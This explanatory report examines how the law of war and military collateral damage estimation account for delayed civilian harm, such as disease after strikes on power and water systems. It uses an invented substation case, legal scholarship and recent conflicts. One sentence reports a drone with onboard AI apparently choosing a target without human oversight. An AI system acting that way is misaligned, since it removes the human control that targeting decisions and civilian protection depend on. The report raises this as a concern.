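# Accounting for Delayed and Indirect Civilian Harm in Military Targeting and AI Decision Systems

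## What delayed harm from an attack is, with an example to follow

Delayed civilian harm is death, injury or illness that civilians suffer days, months or years after a military attack. It often comes through the loss of a service. For example, a strike that cuts the power to a waterworks may kill nobody at the site but leave people across the city drinking dirty water and falling ill over the following weeks. Armed forces have a formal procedure, called collateral damage estimation, for predicting the incidental harm from a planned strike, and the law of war has a rule for comparing that harm with the military gain. Both are much easier to apply to people near the target than to people who fall ill weeks later.

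Damage of this kind is common in current wars. McAvoy, Rogers and Gillard (2026), in *Speed, Scale and Disregard*, reviewed six conflict settings for the Norwegian Refugee Council, an aid organisation: the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Gaza, Iran, Lebanon, Sudan and Ukraine. All six had very large-scale damage to the objects and services that civilian life depends on. Damage to energy systems was central, because when power fails, so do water treatment, health care, refrigerated supply chains, telecommunications and banking. Morais Figueiredo (2026), in *Strengthening the protection of civilian infrastructure in armed conflict*, writes that strikes on such systems may in time cause far more deaths than the initial attack. Clark Orr, writing for the Center for Civilians in Conflict, an advocacy group, makes the stronger claim that in recent conflicts the later deaths have far outnumbered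 the direct ones. "May" is safer, because death certificates rarely name a power cut as the cause, so anyone who counts these deaths has to estimate how many people would have died anyway. The deaths above that number are called excess deaths.

### Indirect, delayed and distant

Direct effects are the deaths, injuries and damage that the explosion itself causes, at or near the point of impact. Reverberating effects follow from the direct effects through at least one further causal step. A man killed by flying debris is a direct casualty, and the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR, 2022) counts debris as a direct effect along with blast, heat and fragments. A child who catches cholera because the same explosion broke a water main is a casualty of a reverberating effect.

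UNIDIR describes the effects of an attack as a chain with three levels, of which only the first is direct: physical damage, then changes in key services, then changes in people's well-being. Gillard (2018) gives an example with all three levels in *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities*. An attack damages a power station, which shuts down the water purification system, and civilians fall ill and die.

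The same terms can mean different things in different documents. Orr lists "indirect", "knock-on" and "second- and third-order" as other names for reverberating effects. In NATO's handbook on protecting civilians, however, "second order" covers consequences such as flying debris, as UNIDIR notes, and only "third order" corresponds to reverberating effects. A staff officer who writes "second-order effects" to mean an epidemic could therefore be understood to mean a falling wall.

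A more serious confusion comes from definitions that combine causal steps, time and distance. UNIDIR describes reverberating effects as harm "beyond the time of the explosion and immediate blast zone". A definition that Orr quotes covers harms "not directly or immediately caused by the attack". Indirect harm is usually delayed and distant, but it can be immediate or nearby.

Suppose a strike cuts the power to a hospital next door, the backup generator fails to start, and a patient on a ventilator dies within minutes. That death is indirect, but it is neither delayed nor distant. If the blast also burns a woman who dies of her injuries five weeks later, her death is direct but delayed. An unexploded shell that kills a farmer a year after the battle is harder to classify. His death is direct if we count causal steps, because the shell's own explosion kills him, but UNIDIR includes contamination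 from explosive ordnance among the reverberating effects.

Harm can also occur far from an attack without being delayed. If an attack breaches a dam, the flood may drown people forty kilometres downstream that same afternoon. With narrow exceptions, the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions forbids attacks on dams, dykes and nuclear power stations, even when they are military objectives, if the attack may release dangerous forces and so cause severe civilian losses.

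The distinctions matter because each property causes a different problem for an assessor. Every extra causal step is another place where a prediction can go wrong. Delay gives engineers time to repair the damage, but it also gives other causes time to contribute to deaths, and the harm may occur after staff have closed their file on the strike. Distant victims fall outside the circle an analyst draws around the target. Some experts would exclude harm that is too "remote", but Gillard objects that they do not define the word. It could mean many causal steps, many months or many kilometres, and each test would exclude different people.

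### How a targeting decision runs

Targeting procedures vary between armed forces, but the six-phase sequence in NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) is fairly representative.

The cycle begins with the commander's intent. Political leaders set the limits, and the commander states what the operation must achieve. In the second phase, target development, intelligence staff study the adversary's forces as a system, work out which parts matter and build a file on each candidate target. A validation board, which the commander normally chairs, checks the candidates against the plan and the law. Valid targets go on a target list, some of them with restrictions, and protected objects go on a no-strike list. In the third phase, capabilities analysis, planners ask which lawful action could produce the effect they want and what unwanted effects it would have. The commander then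 sets priorities and gives or refuses final approval. Subordinate units plan the mission in detail and carry it out. In the last phase, assessment, staff compare the result with the aim, track civilian casualties and recommend whether to strike again.

Deliberate targeting is for targets that the force knows about in advance. Dynamic targeting is for those that turn up or become urgent during current operations, typically within a 24-hour period, and it leaves much less time for analysis. Because a substation does not move, it would normally go through the deliberate process, which gives staff time to ask an engineer what it supplies.

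Four people matter most in a targeting decision. The commander is responsible for it. The intelligence analyst establishes what an object is, what it does and how certain those findings are. *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* argues that a reasonable targeting decision depends on this work (IHL is international humanitarian law, or the law of war). The legal adviser reviews the target against the law and the force's rules of engagement, and can ask for more intelligence, but only advises. The damage estimator, a certified analyst, produces the collateral damage estimate, which NATO states should aid the commander's judgement and not replace it. NATO also asks the targeting staff as a whole to look further ahead by assessing "higher order effects" and the consequences of damaged infrastructure for the population.

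This work now also involves decision-support systems, software that gathers information, analyses it or recommends a course of action while a person formally decides. In targeting, such a system might combine reports from many sensors, propose an object as a candidate target or estimate how many civilians are nearby. It differs from a weapon that picks its own target. In his foreword to the report by McAvoy and colleagues, Jan Egeland mentions at least one documented case in which a drone with onboard AI apparently did that without human oversight. McAvoy and colleagues warn that AI-assisted target generation produces targets faster than human reviewers can validate them. A reviewer who cannot check a recommendation is only formally making the decision.

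### Lawful targets and two separate duties

An attacker may strike only military objectives. Under Additional Protocol I, an object qualifies only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A power line to an abandoned barracks might once have met both conditions and now meet neither.

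A dual-use object, such as a power grid in many cases, serves both military and civilian purposes. NATO's members disagree on whether this makes it a military objective. Under NATO doctrine, a dual-use object may or may not be one. Germany recorded a formal reservation that such an object is a military objective by definition. The United States recorded one that every object either is a military objective or is not, and that dual-use objects lose their protected status because of their military use. The disagreement matters less in practice because NATO doctrine requires a proportionality test even after an object is found to be a lawful target. The doctrine specifically identifies dual-use objects as a source of proportionality concerns because of the long-lasting impact on civilians.

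The proportionality rule in Additional Protocol I covers three kinds of incidental harm: civilian deaths, civilian injuries and damage to civilian objects. It prohibits an attack if the harm that "may be expected" is "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The rule also binds states outside the treaty because it is customary law. In the ICRC's study of custom, Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck found that state practice establishes the rule in both wars between states and civil wars.

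The proportionality rule concerns the civilian harm an attacker could expect beforehand, so the actual outcome does not by itself make an attack lawful or unlawful. The usual standard is reasonable foreseeability, meaning what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected. The rule's text applies the word "direct" to the military advantage and not to the civilian harm, but states and scholars still disagree about which reverberating effects an attacker must count.

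Those who plan or decide on an attack have a separate duty to take all feasible precautions, in their choice of means and methods, to avoid civilian harm or at least minimise it. This duty applies even when the expected harm is well short of excessive. Suppose a strike at noon would kill five passers-by and the same strike at night would kill none, with no loss of military advantage. Five deaths might not be excessive in relation to a very important target, but the noon strike is still unlawful if waiting until night is feasible. A commander who has taken every feasible precaution and still expects excessive harm must not attack. According to an ICRC report on a meeting of experts, incidental harm can be lawful only if the attacker meets both conditions.

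### The substation

In an invented example, an electrical substation powers a military headquarters and the pumps that bring water to a city of 400,000 people, where about 200 people die from all causes in a normal month. An opposing force is considering a strike on the substation. The standard collateral damage estimate predicts 2 civilian deaths near the point of impact.

All the figures here are assumed and don't describe a real city or strike. The case also assumes that the substation qualifies as a military objective, because the headquarters relies on it and cutting the power would give the attacker a definite advantage. The substation is dual-use, and the difficult part of the decision concerns the pumps.

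The 2 predicted deaths are direct effects. Dry taps would be a change in services, on the second level of UNIDIR's chain, and any illness that followed would be on the third. If monthly deaths in the city rose by one per cent as a result, 2 more people, as many as in the direct estimate, would die each month the rise lasted. How much deaths would rise, if at all, depends on whether the pumps have their own generators, how much water the tanks hold, how soon engineers could repair the damage, and what people would drink in the meantime.

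Before and after such a strike, the people responsible have to answer these questions:

1. Which of the later deaths and illnesses does the law require the commander to count?
2. What does the predicted figure of 2 deaths cover, and whom does it leave out?
3. By what steps would the loss of the pumps lead to illness or hunger, and how quickly?
4. How many deaths above the normal 200 a month should the staff expect, and how wide is the uncertainty?
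5. How should the commander weigh those deaths against the military advantage, and could a changed plan prevent some of them?
6. Who finds out afterwards what happened to the city's water and its people, and who acts on the findings?

If AI has a part in the decision, there are three more:

7. Would the targeting tools now in use register that the substation also runs the pumps?
8. Can designers write an objective for an AI system that gives proper weight to a death several months away?
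9. How can anyone train or test such a system when the outcome that matters arrives long after its recommendation?

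## Deciding which delayed harms the law counts

For many years lawyers applied the proportionality rule only to harm within some radius of the point of impact, as Robert Kolb, a professor of international law in Geneva, recalls in the Lieber Institute's *Indirect or Reverberating Excessive Collateral Damage in Modern IHL* (2025). On that view, the commander in the substation example would count only the 2 people near the explosion. Few lawyers defend it today. Lawyers now disagree about whether an attacker must count every later death that it could reasonably have foreseen, or may leave out deaths that are foreseeable but "remote".

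### Foreseeable harm and remote harm

Robinson and Nohle (2016), in *Proportionality and precautions in attack*, argue in detail for counting all reasonably foreseeable harm. Both were legal advisers at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which takes the same position. They start from the words "may be expected" in Additional Protocol I, which set no limit of time or distance. The treaty's negotiators, who met between 1974 and 1977, rejected proposals to confine the rule to the immediate vicinity of the target. The treaty also requires "constant care" to spare civilians, so Robinson and Nohle read its ambiguous wording in the civilians' favour. They apply the standard of a reasonable commander, who ought to know more than an ordinary person about how electricity and water depend on each other.

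Robinson and Nohle's evidence from state practice is weaker than it first looks. In 2006 the 76 states at a review conference on conventional weapons agreed by consensus that the foreseeable effects of explosive remnants of war, such as unexploded shells, are relevant to proportionality. But a death from an old shell takes only one causal step. The states accepted that a delayed death still counts, but they did not have to decide whether the same is true after a longer chain of events, such as when damage to a substation stops a water pump and someone dies from drinking contaminated tap water. Robinson and Nohle also cite a 2006 US Army manual's instruction to leaders to consider "second and third-order effects", but the manual's example is damage to nearby buildings.

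In November 2022, more than 80 states, including the United States, endorsed a Political Declaration on explosive weapons in populated areas. They committed their forces to consider the direct and indirect effects on civilians that they can reasonably foresee. The declaration is not legally binding, so it is better evidence of what those governments consider sound policy than of what they believe the law requires.

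Gillard reaches the same result as Robinson and Nohle by asking whether the harm would have happened without the attack, and whether a reasonable person in the attacker's place should have foreseen it. In her view, neither the number of causal steps nor the number of months is decisive. In *Some Reflections on the “Incidental Harm” Side of Proportionality Assessments*, Gillard also argues from consistency. Several states insist on counting the military advantage of an attack as a whole, including advantage that arrives later, so they must count harm over the same period. If the attacker of the substation counts a month of disruption at the headquarters, it must also count a month without pumps. This argument works better for setting a minimum period than a maximum. If the headquarters found a generator within two days while the city's water stayed unsafe for weeks, it would be odd to stop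 counting civilian harm after two days.

The case for leaving out remote harm is mainly practical. Robinson and Nohle report that the lawyer Christopher Greenwood argued in 2002 for counting only the risk from unexploded munitions during an attack and in the hours after it. He wrote that the later risk depends on when civilians return, who clears the ground and how much the controlling party cares about civilians, none of which an attacker can assess in advance. Pakistan and the United States supported him. Kenneth Rizer had warned in 2001 that open-ended counting of indirect effects "opens up a Pandora's box", because nobody can define when an effect becomes too remote. Gillard replies that such uncertainties make harm harder to foresee but don't justify ignoring harm that the attacker does foresee.

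Much depends on whether "remote" means more than "unforeseeable". Robinson and Nohle accept that some effects are too remote to count, but they mean effects that no reasonable commander could have predicted. The two readings differ only on harm that is predictable but far off. Suppose an engineer tells the staff that the substation would take ten weeks to replace, and a public health doctor expects typhoid deaths from the sixth week. Robinson and Nohle would count those deaths. A lawyer who excludes remote harm even when it is predictable could leave them out, but would have to explain why deaths in the sixth week are too remote to count when deaths in the first week are not.

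### The sentence in the US Manual

Section 5.12.1.3 of the US Department of Defense's Law of War Manual covers "immediate or direct harms foreseeably resulting from the attack". The next sentence excludes more distant ones: "Remote harms that could result from the attack do not need to be considered". Just Security's *The Principle of Proportionality in the DoD Law of War Manual* compares this with the view of Yoram Dinstein, an Israeli authority on the law of war, that only effects "both expected and not too remote" should be considered.

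The Manual's own example shows that the commander cannot ignore the pumps altogether, although the sentence read alone seems to allow it. If destroying a power plant would be expected to cut power to a local hospital and so kill or injure civilians soon afterwards, the attacker must count those deaths and injuries. This harm is indirect on any definition, because the patients die from the hospital's loss of power and not from the strike itself. "Direct" in the Manual therefore cannot mean "in one causal step". The limit comes from the words "soon after", which leave it unclear whether the typhoid deaths in the sixth week count. Two of the Manual's other examples, a bereaved family's loss of income and the jobs lost when a factory burns, do not settle the question. Both would be excluded on either reading, because neither is a death, an injury or damage to an object.

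Older American guidance was more demanding. The Just Security essay quotes a 1999 paper by the department's General Counsel on the bombing of Baghdad's power system, which concluded that a commander cannot properly weigh an attack on shared infrastructure without a reasonable effort to discover whether civilians depend on it for "public health and safety". A 2006 army legal handbook repeated the point. If commanders must try to find out whether civilians depend on the infrastructure, it is hard to see why they would be free to disregard what they learn.

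The department last revised the Manual on 31 July 2023, the third update since 2015. According to the Lieber Institute's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* (2023), the changes concerned the presumption that people and objects are civilian and the steps for verifying a target. They left the sentence on remote harms in place. The Just Security essay, published after the update, recommends replacing that sentence with a reference to "direct or indirect harms reasonably foreseeable". The department does not appear to have done so.

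### Kolb's nine cases

Kolb, who also belongs to the legal section of the Swiss military high command, prefers to settle the question by looking at cases. He sorts nine cases, some real and some from military exercises, into three where the harm is clearly excessive, three where it clearly is not, and three where it is doubtful. He draws four tests from them: whether the harm is excessive, whether the attacker could foresee it, whether someone could replace or repair what is lost, and how probable the harm is.

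In the clearest cases, delayed harm counts because it was foreseeable. Aleppo, in a dry region of Syria, drew its drinking water from a station outside the town, and military objectives lay near the station and its aqueducts. Kolb writes that even "an untalented commander" would know what the station was for, or could find out. When the Kakhovka dam in Ukraine broke in June 2023, the flood was direct harm, and the loss of the reservoir, which supplied drinking water and irrigation, was indirect. Kolb finds both plainly excessive. He also includes the 2014 shelling of Gaza's only power plant among these cases, but writes more cautiously that the effects on water, sewage, hospitals and bakeries "may seem disproportionate".

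He treats the 1991 bombing of Iraq's power system differently. It led to a great many later deaths, but commanders at the time may not have known enough to expect them. What happened in Iraq is now common military knowledge, so a commander who strikes a power grid today cannot claim the same ignorance. More kinds of harm become foreseeable as the record of past wars grows.

The test of replacement or repair explains some of the harder cases. In one exercise, an attacker takes precautions to protect a generating station near the target and reasonably assumes that engineers will soon repair any light damage. An exceptional shortage of spare parts then delays the repairs. Kolb does not count the extra harm, because the attacker could not have foreseen the shortage. The theatre in Mariupol, which Russian forces hit in March 2022, served as a hub for food, water and medicine. The strike did extensive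 immediate damage, but Kolb is unsure whether the later harm counts, since aid workers might have been able to move the hub to another building. He contrasts the theatre with a power station that supplies three large hospitals whose batteries last a few hours. If repairs take weeks and the patients cannot be moved, the later deaths count.

Kolb notes that if Gaza had had other power stations, the civilian harm would have been smaller, but the military advantage might have been smaller too, because the armed forces could also have used those stations. In the substation case, a planner who argues that a second line will keep the city's pumps running has to ask whether that line will also keep the headquarters running.

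Two of the cases depend on probability. In the first, a bomb might damage a nearby laboratory and release dangerous viruses, but the attacker has taken precautions that make this very unlikely. Kolb considers the risk too slight to count under the proportionality rule, though the possible harm is grave enough that a sensible commander might still call off the attack. In the second, an attacker destroys military satellites and leaves debris in orbit. Debris from one satellite adds little to what is already there, but destroying enough of them makes damage to civilian satellites probable. Kolb does not say how many that would take.

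The remaining two cases concern the kind and scale of the harm. NATO's bombing of the Serbian state broadcaster in 1999 killed 16 people, but its main indirect effect was to interrupt broadcasts for some hours. Kolb judges this interruption too small to be excessive and probably not the kind of harm the rule covers. The 2022 attack on the Viasat satellite network cut off about 9,000 French internet subscribers for two weeks. Losing a connection is not an injury, but the attack also ruined modems, which are arguably civilian objects, so Kolb leaves the case open.

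Kolb is most permissive about cases of doubt, holding that a commander need not assume the worst and may go ahead when it is unclear whether excessive harm will follow. Greenwood would go further and count a consequence only if it is more likely than not. Robinson and Nohle object that a harm with a 40 per cent chance is still foreseeable. Gillard agrees that "expected" implies no particular degree of certainty, and lets probability affect only how much weight a harm gets.

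Their view seems better for delayed harm, which often consists of several moderate risks. Suppose the loss of the pumps creates a 40 per cent chance of an outbreak in each of four districts, and the outbreaks are independent. Greenwood's test, applied to one outbreak at a time, counts none of them. But the chance of no outbreaks at all is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 13 per cent, so the chance of at least one is about 87 per cent, and an attacker would be wrong to expect none.

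### Which kinds of harm qualify

Delayed deaths clearly fit the proportionality rule's list of death, injury and damage to civilian objects. Illness fits less obviously, because doctors distinguish disease from injury, which is caused by an external force. Gillard finds nothing in the negotiating history to suggest that the drafters wanted to exclude disease. Excluding it would also be absurd, Gillard argues, because an attacker would count the burns from a nuclear explosion but not the radiation sickness. So a cholera patient in the substation city counts even if she recovers.

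Loss of function is more disputed. The substation is a military objective, so on Gillard's account damage to the substation itself is not damage to a civilian object. Lawyers generally agree that the attacker must count the deaths, injuries and damage to other civilian objects that follow when the substation stops serving the city. They disagree about whether the loss of service itself also counts. Gillard finds no basis in the treaty for counting it. Robinson and Nohle cite considerable support for counting it, including a Dutch army manual under which commanders should consider the harm of ending an object's civilian function. If a one-room school becomes a military communications centre, Gillard would leave the lost lessons out of the proportionality assessment, while her opponents would give them some weight.

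The disagreement may matter little for the city's water, since a long interruption soon causes illness, which both sides count. It matters more for services whose loss makes life worse without measurably making people ill.

Lost wages and displacement as such fall outside the rule, although Gillard would count displacement indirectly by giving more weight to the destruction of occupied homes than of business premises. If 50,000 people left the substation city because the taps had run dry, their departure would not itself be incidental harm. A child's case of measles in the camp where they ended up might be, if the attacker could have foreseen it.

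Whether mental harm counts is disputed. Two people who took part in the negotiations in the 1970s told Gillard that, as they remembered it, nobody had considered the subject. She sees no reason in principle to exclude mental harm, and would consider its severity and likelihood in the weighing. Most of the state practice she examined does not count it, and she could not tell whether governments believe the law lets them leave it out or simply find such harm too hard to predict.

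### When someone else could have prevented the harm

A defender might leave the substation unrepaired, keep its diesel for tanks instead of running the pumps, or fail to ration the water left in the reservoirs. An attacker will be tempted to blame the defender for the resulting deaths, which a competent government could have prevented.

Gillard argues that a second actor's conduct does not by itself break the link between an attack and the harm that follows. She excludes harm only if it results from someone else's conduct and does not arise from the attack's physical effects. She therefore counts the deaths of involuntary human shields, because the attacker's weapon kills them even though the enemy put them there, but not the deaths of prisoners whom the enemy executes in revenge. If sanctions stop a country from buying spare parts for a water plant damaged in the attack, the resulting disease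 counts, even though other governments imposed the sanctions.

The same test produces fairly clear results for the substation. Deaths from unrepaired equipment, hoarded diesel or badly rationed water arise from the loss of power, so the attack is one of their causes. If the pumps were running again and the authorities shut off water to one district to punish its residents, the deaths there would not count, because they would not arise from the attack's physical effects.

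The deaths must also be foreseeable, which depends partly on what the attacker knows. Robinson and Nohle list circumstances that make long and severe harm predictable: sanctions, a blockade, years of neglect, or a pattern of refusing engineers access to damaged sites. An attacker that has seen the defender leave three other substations unrepaired cannot assume it will repair the fourth. Without such evidence, the attacker has no duty to anticipate that a government will let its own citizens die of thirst.

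Gillard is also wary of the opposite assumption, that someone will repair the damage or relieve its effects. An attacker may take foreseeable repairs into account, but war is so unpredictable that they should rarely carry much weight. She gives almost no weight to relief from humanitarian agencies, and calls it perverse to justify more harm by expecting aid workers to deal with it. Kolb gives more weight to the spare parts, but his attacker expected only light damage and saw even that as a remote possibility. A planner who means to destroy a substation has much less reason to count on a quick repair.

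One objection to Gillard's approach is that it rewards neglect. The worse a government treats its people, the more foreseeable deaths an attacker must count, and the safer the government's dual-use objects become. The objection is fair, and the same problem arises with human shields. But under Additional Protocol I, a violation by one side does not release the other from its duties towards civilians, and the people without water do not control how the diesel is distributed.

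### Rules that apply without any weighing

Some attacks are unlawful whatever their military value, so a legal adviser has to check for them before anyone weighs civilian harm against military advantage. Article 54 of Additional Protocol I bans the starvation of civilians as a method of warfare. It also bans attacking, destroying, removing or rendering useless the objects that civilians need to survive, if the purpose is to deny civilians sustenance. The treaty's examples include crops, livestock, drinking water installations and irrigation works.

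The city's pumps are a drinking water installation. The substation is not on the list, but the list is not exhaustive, and cutting the power to a pump arguably renders it useless. Whether the attack breaches this ban then depends on the attacker's purpose. If the commander wants to disable the headquarters and regrets the effect on the pumps, the attack does not breach the ban, and the proportionality rule applies next. An attack meant to deprive the city of water until it surrenders is unlawful, however important the headquarters may be.

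Article 54 makes an exception for objects that directly support military action, but the attacker may never take action against them that is likely to leave civilians with so little food or water that they starve or have to move away. This limit covers forced movement, which the proportionality rule leaves out, and it applies regardless of the military advantage. Whether it protects the substation depends on whether a lawyer treats the power supply as part of the waterworks. A careful adviser would raise the point even if the commander's purpose were faultless.

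Article 56 of the treaty bans releasing dangerous forces from dams, dykes and nuclear power stations, with only narrow exceptions. An attacker may strike a nuclear power station only if its electricity gives regular, significant and direct support to military operations and there is no other feasible way to end that support. For dams and dykes, the enemy must also be using them for something other than their normal function. According to the ICRC's study of custom, the customary rule that binds states outside the treaty is looser and requires particular care. Robinson and Nohle take Articles 54 and 56 as support for their wider argument, since the drafters presumably protected these objects because they could foresee what would happen to civilians without them.

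### The criminal threshold and the warrants over Ukraine's grid

An attack can break the proportionality rule without being a crime that the International Criminal Court can try. The court's statute requires harm that is "clearly excessive", whereas Additional Protocol I requires only "excessive" harm. The statute also requires that the attacker act "in the knowledge that such attack will cause" the harm, while the Protocol covers harm that "may be expected". This second difference may matter more for delayed deaths, because a prosecutor has to show what a particular commander knew about pumps and disease, not just what a reasonable commander would have worked out. Gillard stresses that the stricter criminal test does not change the underlying rule, so a planner cannot treat "not clearly excessive" as permission.

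In 2024 the court applied these provisions in four arrest warrants over a campaign of strikes on Ukrainian power plants and substations between October 2022 and March 2023. In March 2024 its judges issued warrants for Sergei Kobylash, who had commanded Russia's long-range aviation, and Viktor Sokolov, who had commanded its Black Sea Fleet. In June they issued warrants for Sergei Shoigu, the former defence minister, and Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the general staff.

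The judges found reasonable grounds to believe that the strikes were aimed at civilian objects. They added that, even where an installation might have been a military objective, the expected civilian harm would have been clearly excessive. This second finding is the important one here because it means that, even under the stricter criminal test, the expected civilian harm must still be weighed when a substation is a military objective. The judges also cited the crime against humanity of inhumane acts. But these are findings for arrest warrants, not convictions, and the court has kept the text of the warrants secret. Nobody outside the court can tell how the judges counted people who lost heat, water or medical care, or how far into the winter they looked.

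### Energy sites and data centres in 2026

The war with Iran brought these questions into public debate. On 8 March 2026, American and Israeli strikes set fire to oil depots and refineries around Tehran. The next month, President Trump threatened to destroy Iran's bridges and power plants unless it opened the Strait of Hormuz, according to National Review's *No, Attacks on Civilian Infrastructure Are Not Banned Under International Law*. Mike Waltz, the US ambassador to the United Nations, said that destroying infrastructure with a history of dual military use "is not a war crime". Just Security's *On Ambassador Waltz’s Defense of Potential Law of War Violations* calls his position "only partly correct", since an object's use is one of several factors that determine whether attacking it is lawful.

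Much of the debate has been about what makes an object a lawful target. *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* (Schmitt, 2026) restates the treaty's test of effective contribution and definite advantage. An article in Lawfare warns against treating a city's infrastructure as one large target when the law requires a justification for each object. Alex Grif of the Center for Civilians in Conflict looks at the strikes on Iran's South Pars gas field and Iran's retaliation against energy sites in Qatar and Saudi Arabia. He sees a pattern in which governments treat essential infrastructure as a legitimate target once they can assert a military reason. These arguments are necessary, but the question of which delayed harms to count arises only after an object qualifies as a target.

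In *Oil Infrastructure as Military Objectives* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), Ayesha Youssuf Abbasi argues that smoke, polluted rain and contaminated soil are well-known results of bombing a refinery, publicly documented after the Kuwaiti oil fires of 1991 and NATO's strikes on petrochemical plants in 1999. She concludes that an attacker cannot call such harm speculative and must weigh it even if the refinery is a military objective. This is a strong argument that the harm is foreseeable, but it does not establish that the harm in Tehran was excessive. Abbasi leaves that question open, and answering it would require an estimate of the illness caused and a judgment of the military gain. She also accepts Schmitt's assessment that the law has not settled how far reverberating effects must be counted.

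Russia and Ukraine have both attacked data centres, and Milanovic and Schmitt (2026), in *Data Centers as Military Objectives*, examine four legal questions that the attacks raise. On Kolb's reasoning about Viasat, the proportionality rule would not count a million people losing access to their bank accounts, though it would count any physical damage to civilian equipment. It would also count the deaths of patients whose hospital had lost its records, if the attacker could have foreseen them. Such deaths may be hard to foresee. An engineer can trace what a substation feeds from a map of the grid, but an outsider may have no way to learn which hospitals rent space on which servers. Kolb doubts that a commander can normally predict how losing one system will affect the internet as a whole.

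Some of the responsibility then falls on the defender, who knows what its data centres hold. Klonowska and Schmitt (2026), in *Data Centers at War*, argue that peacetime decisions about where to put data centres and how to protect them may determine the risks civilians face in war. If a health ministry keeps its patient records in the same building as the army's logistics software, and nobody outside the government knows it, an attacker could destroy both without breaking the proportionality rule.

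## What the standard collateral damage estimate covers and leaves out

The usual procedure for predicting civilian harm covers only people close enough to the target for the explosion to hurt them. It does not estimate later deaths, so a commander who accepts that the law counts those deaths needs another way to estimate them. The fullest public description of the procedure is the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2015 instruction, *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (CJCSI 3160.01B). Many NATO states have adopted the procedure in some form.

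Newer versions have replaced the 2015 text. The next version, 3160.01C, is classified, according to the trade publication Defense Daily, and a D version dates from May 2021. The Pentagon says it routinely updates the method with data on weapons and past strikes, so some of the figures below may have changed. Outsiders cannot tell whether the later versions cover the loss of water or power.

### Five levels and a hazard radius

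The method can be summarized as five questions. Has the force positively identified the target? Are civilians or protected objects within range of the weapon's effects? Could a different weapon or method of attack spare them? If not, how many civilian casualties should the commander expect? Is that harm excessive, or large enough that a more senior commander must decide?

To answer the second question, the analyst draws a line around the target at a set distance, the collateral effects radius. This radius is how far the weapon's effects remain dangerous, plus an allowance for the weapon landing off target. The ground inside the line is the collateral hazard area. If it contains no civilian buildings or other protected objects, the estimate is "low" and the analysis can normally stop. Otherwise, the estimate is "high" and the analyst moves to the next level, which uses more specific information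 and puts more restrictions on the attack to shrink the area.

| Level | What the analyst examines | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Protected objects within reach of any conventional weapon, dual-use status, special hazards | Under 10 per cent chance of a serious wound |
| 2 | The area at risk from guided weapons in general | The same |
| 3 | The area at risk from one particular weapon | The same |
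| 4 | Nearby buildings, by type of construction | Under 1 per cent structural damage |
| 5 | The number of civilian casualties | A casualty limit set for the operation |

At the first three levels, the radius ends where a standing, unprotected person in a summer uniform on open ground has less than a 10 per cent chance of a serious wound. Some danger therefore remains beyond the radius, although the Joint Chiefs round the distances up to be cautious. Level 4 assumes that civilians are indoors, where the main threat is a collapsing building, so its threshold is based on structural damage. That threshold is worded inconsistently, as less than 1 per cent damage in one passage and less than a 1 per cent probability of damage in another.

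Only level 5 produces a number of people. For each affected building, the analyst calculates:

casualties = (affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

The density figures come from tables that list typical numbers of people by type of building, with separate values for day, night and special events such as religious holidays. The casualty factor is either 1 or 0.25, so the formula counts either everyone in the affected area or a quarter of them as casualties. The analyst adds up the estimates for the buildings and rounds the total up to a whole number.

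The analyst then compares the total with the operation's limit, called the non-combatant casualty cut-off value. A strike is rated "5 Low" if the total is at or below the limit, so with a limit of 10, a strike expected to kill 10 civilians is "5 Low". If the total is higher, the strike is rated "5 High", and the Secretary of Defense or the President must approve it unless they have delegated that power.

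According to Defense Daily, the Pentagon removed the cut-off value from its doctrine in 2018. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, a former adviser to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, argues that such a value at least forces a conversation about how many civilian casualties are acceptable. The public record does not make clear what now separates "low" from "high".

### Listed exclusions and an unlisted one

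The Joint Chiefs of Staff list ten limitations and exclusions of the standard estimation method. The method assumes that weapons will not malfunction. It leaves out people whose presence nobody can reasonably predict, such as those walking or driving past. It also leaves out secondary explosions, such as those from stored ammunition set off by a strike, because analysts cannot predict them consistently. It does not cover nuclear weapons or cyber operations. Its tables are based on rolling ground and soft soil, so effects may differ on other terrain. According to a footnote elsewhere in the document, most collateral damage incidents result from attacking a misidentified target, which a more accurate damage radius would not prevent.

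The method neither estimates the loss of services, such as water or electricity, nor lists it among its exclusions. This omission matters because each listed exclusion also serves as a warning. For example, commanders must consider the added risk of secondary explosions, but they get no similar reminder about lost services. A commander who read the list carefully could reasonably conclude that the casualty figure covered everything else.

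The Joint Chiefs stress that the estimate is only one input to a decision and not an exact count. A commander is free to ask how a strike would affect the city's water supply, but an analyst can complete every step of the estimate without considering it.

By contrast, the instruction's appendix on cyber operations and similar methods calls for extensive intelligence to identify "second and higher order effects", because military and civilian users often share networks and damage can spread from one to the other. According to the appendix, no joint method exists for estimating such effects. Planners would therefore have to look for effects on the pumps before switching off the substation with a cyber operation, but the standard method would not require them to do so before bombing it.

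### Plumes and floods

Specialist agencies model some kinds of indirect harm. If a strike might release toxic, biological or radioactive material that the attacker cannot contain, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency models the plume. The Naval Oceanographic Office estimates casualties from flooding if a strike could damage a dam or a canal raised above the surrounding land. The National Center for Medical Intelligence assesses the health risks of contaminated air, food, water or soil. The analyst adds these agencies' casualty figures to the level 5 total.

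The blast itself does not harm the people in those figures, who may live far outside its radius, so the method can include indirect casualties when another agency supplies the number. The instruction does not explain why it covers plumes and floods but not failed services. One likely reason is that a plume or a flood follows physical laws and does much of its damage quickly, whereas illness after a water failure also depends on repairs and on what people drink in the meantime. That difference would be a reason to give illness estimates a wider margin of error rather than leave them out.

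The last step of level 1 comes close to including it, because the analyst must ask whether the attack would cause "widespread, long-term, and/or severe impacts" on civilian health or the environment. Six weeks of unsafe water in a city of 400,000 seems to fit those words. However, the examples given are flooding, uncontrollable fire and toxic or radioactive releases, and the agencies that would receive the case have assigned roles in contamination and flooding. An analyst could fairly answer "yes" for the substation, but the instruction provides no model of water-borne disease to apply next.

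### No-strike lists and dual-use targets

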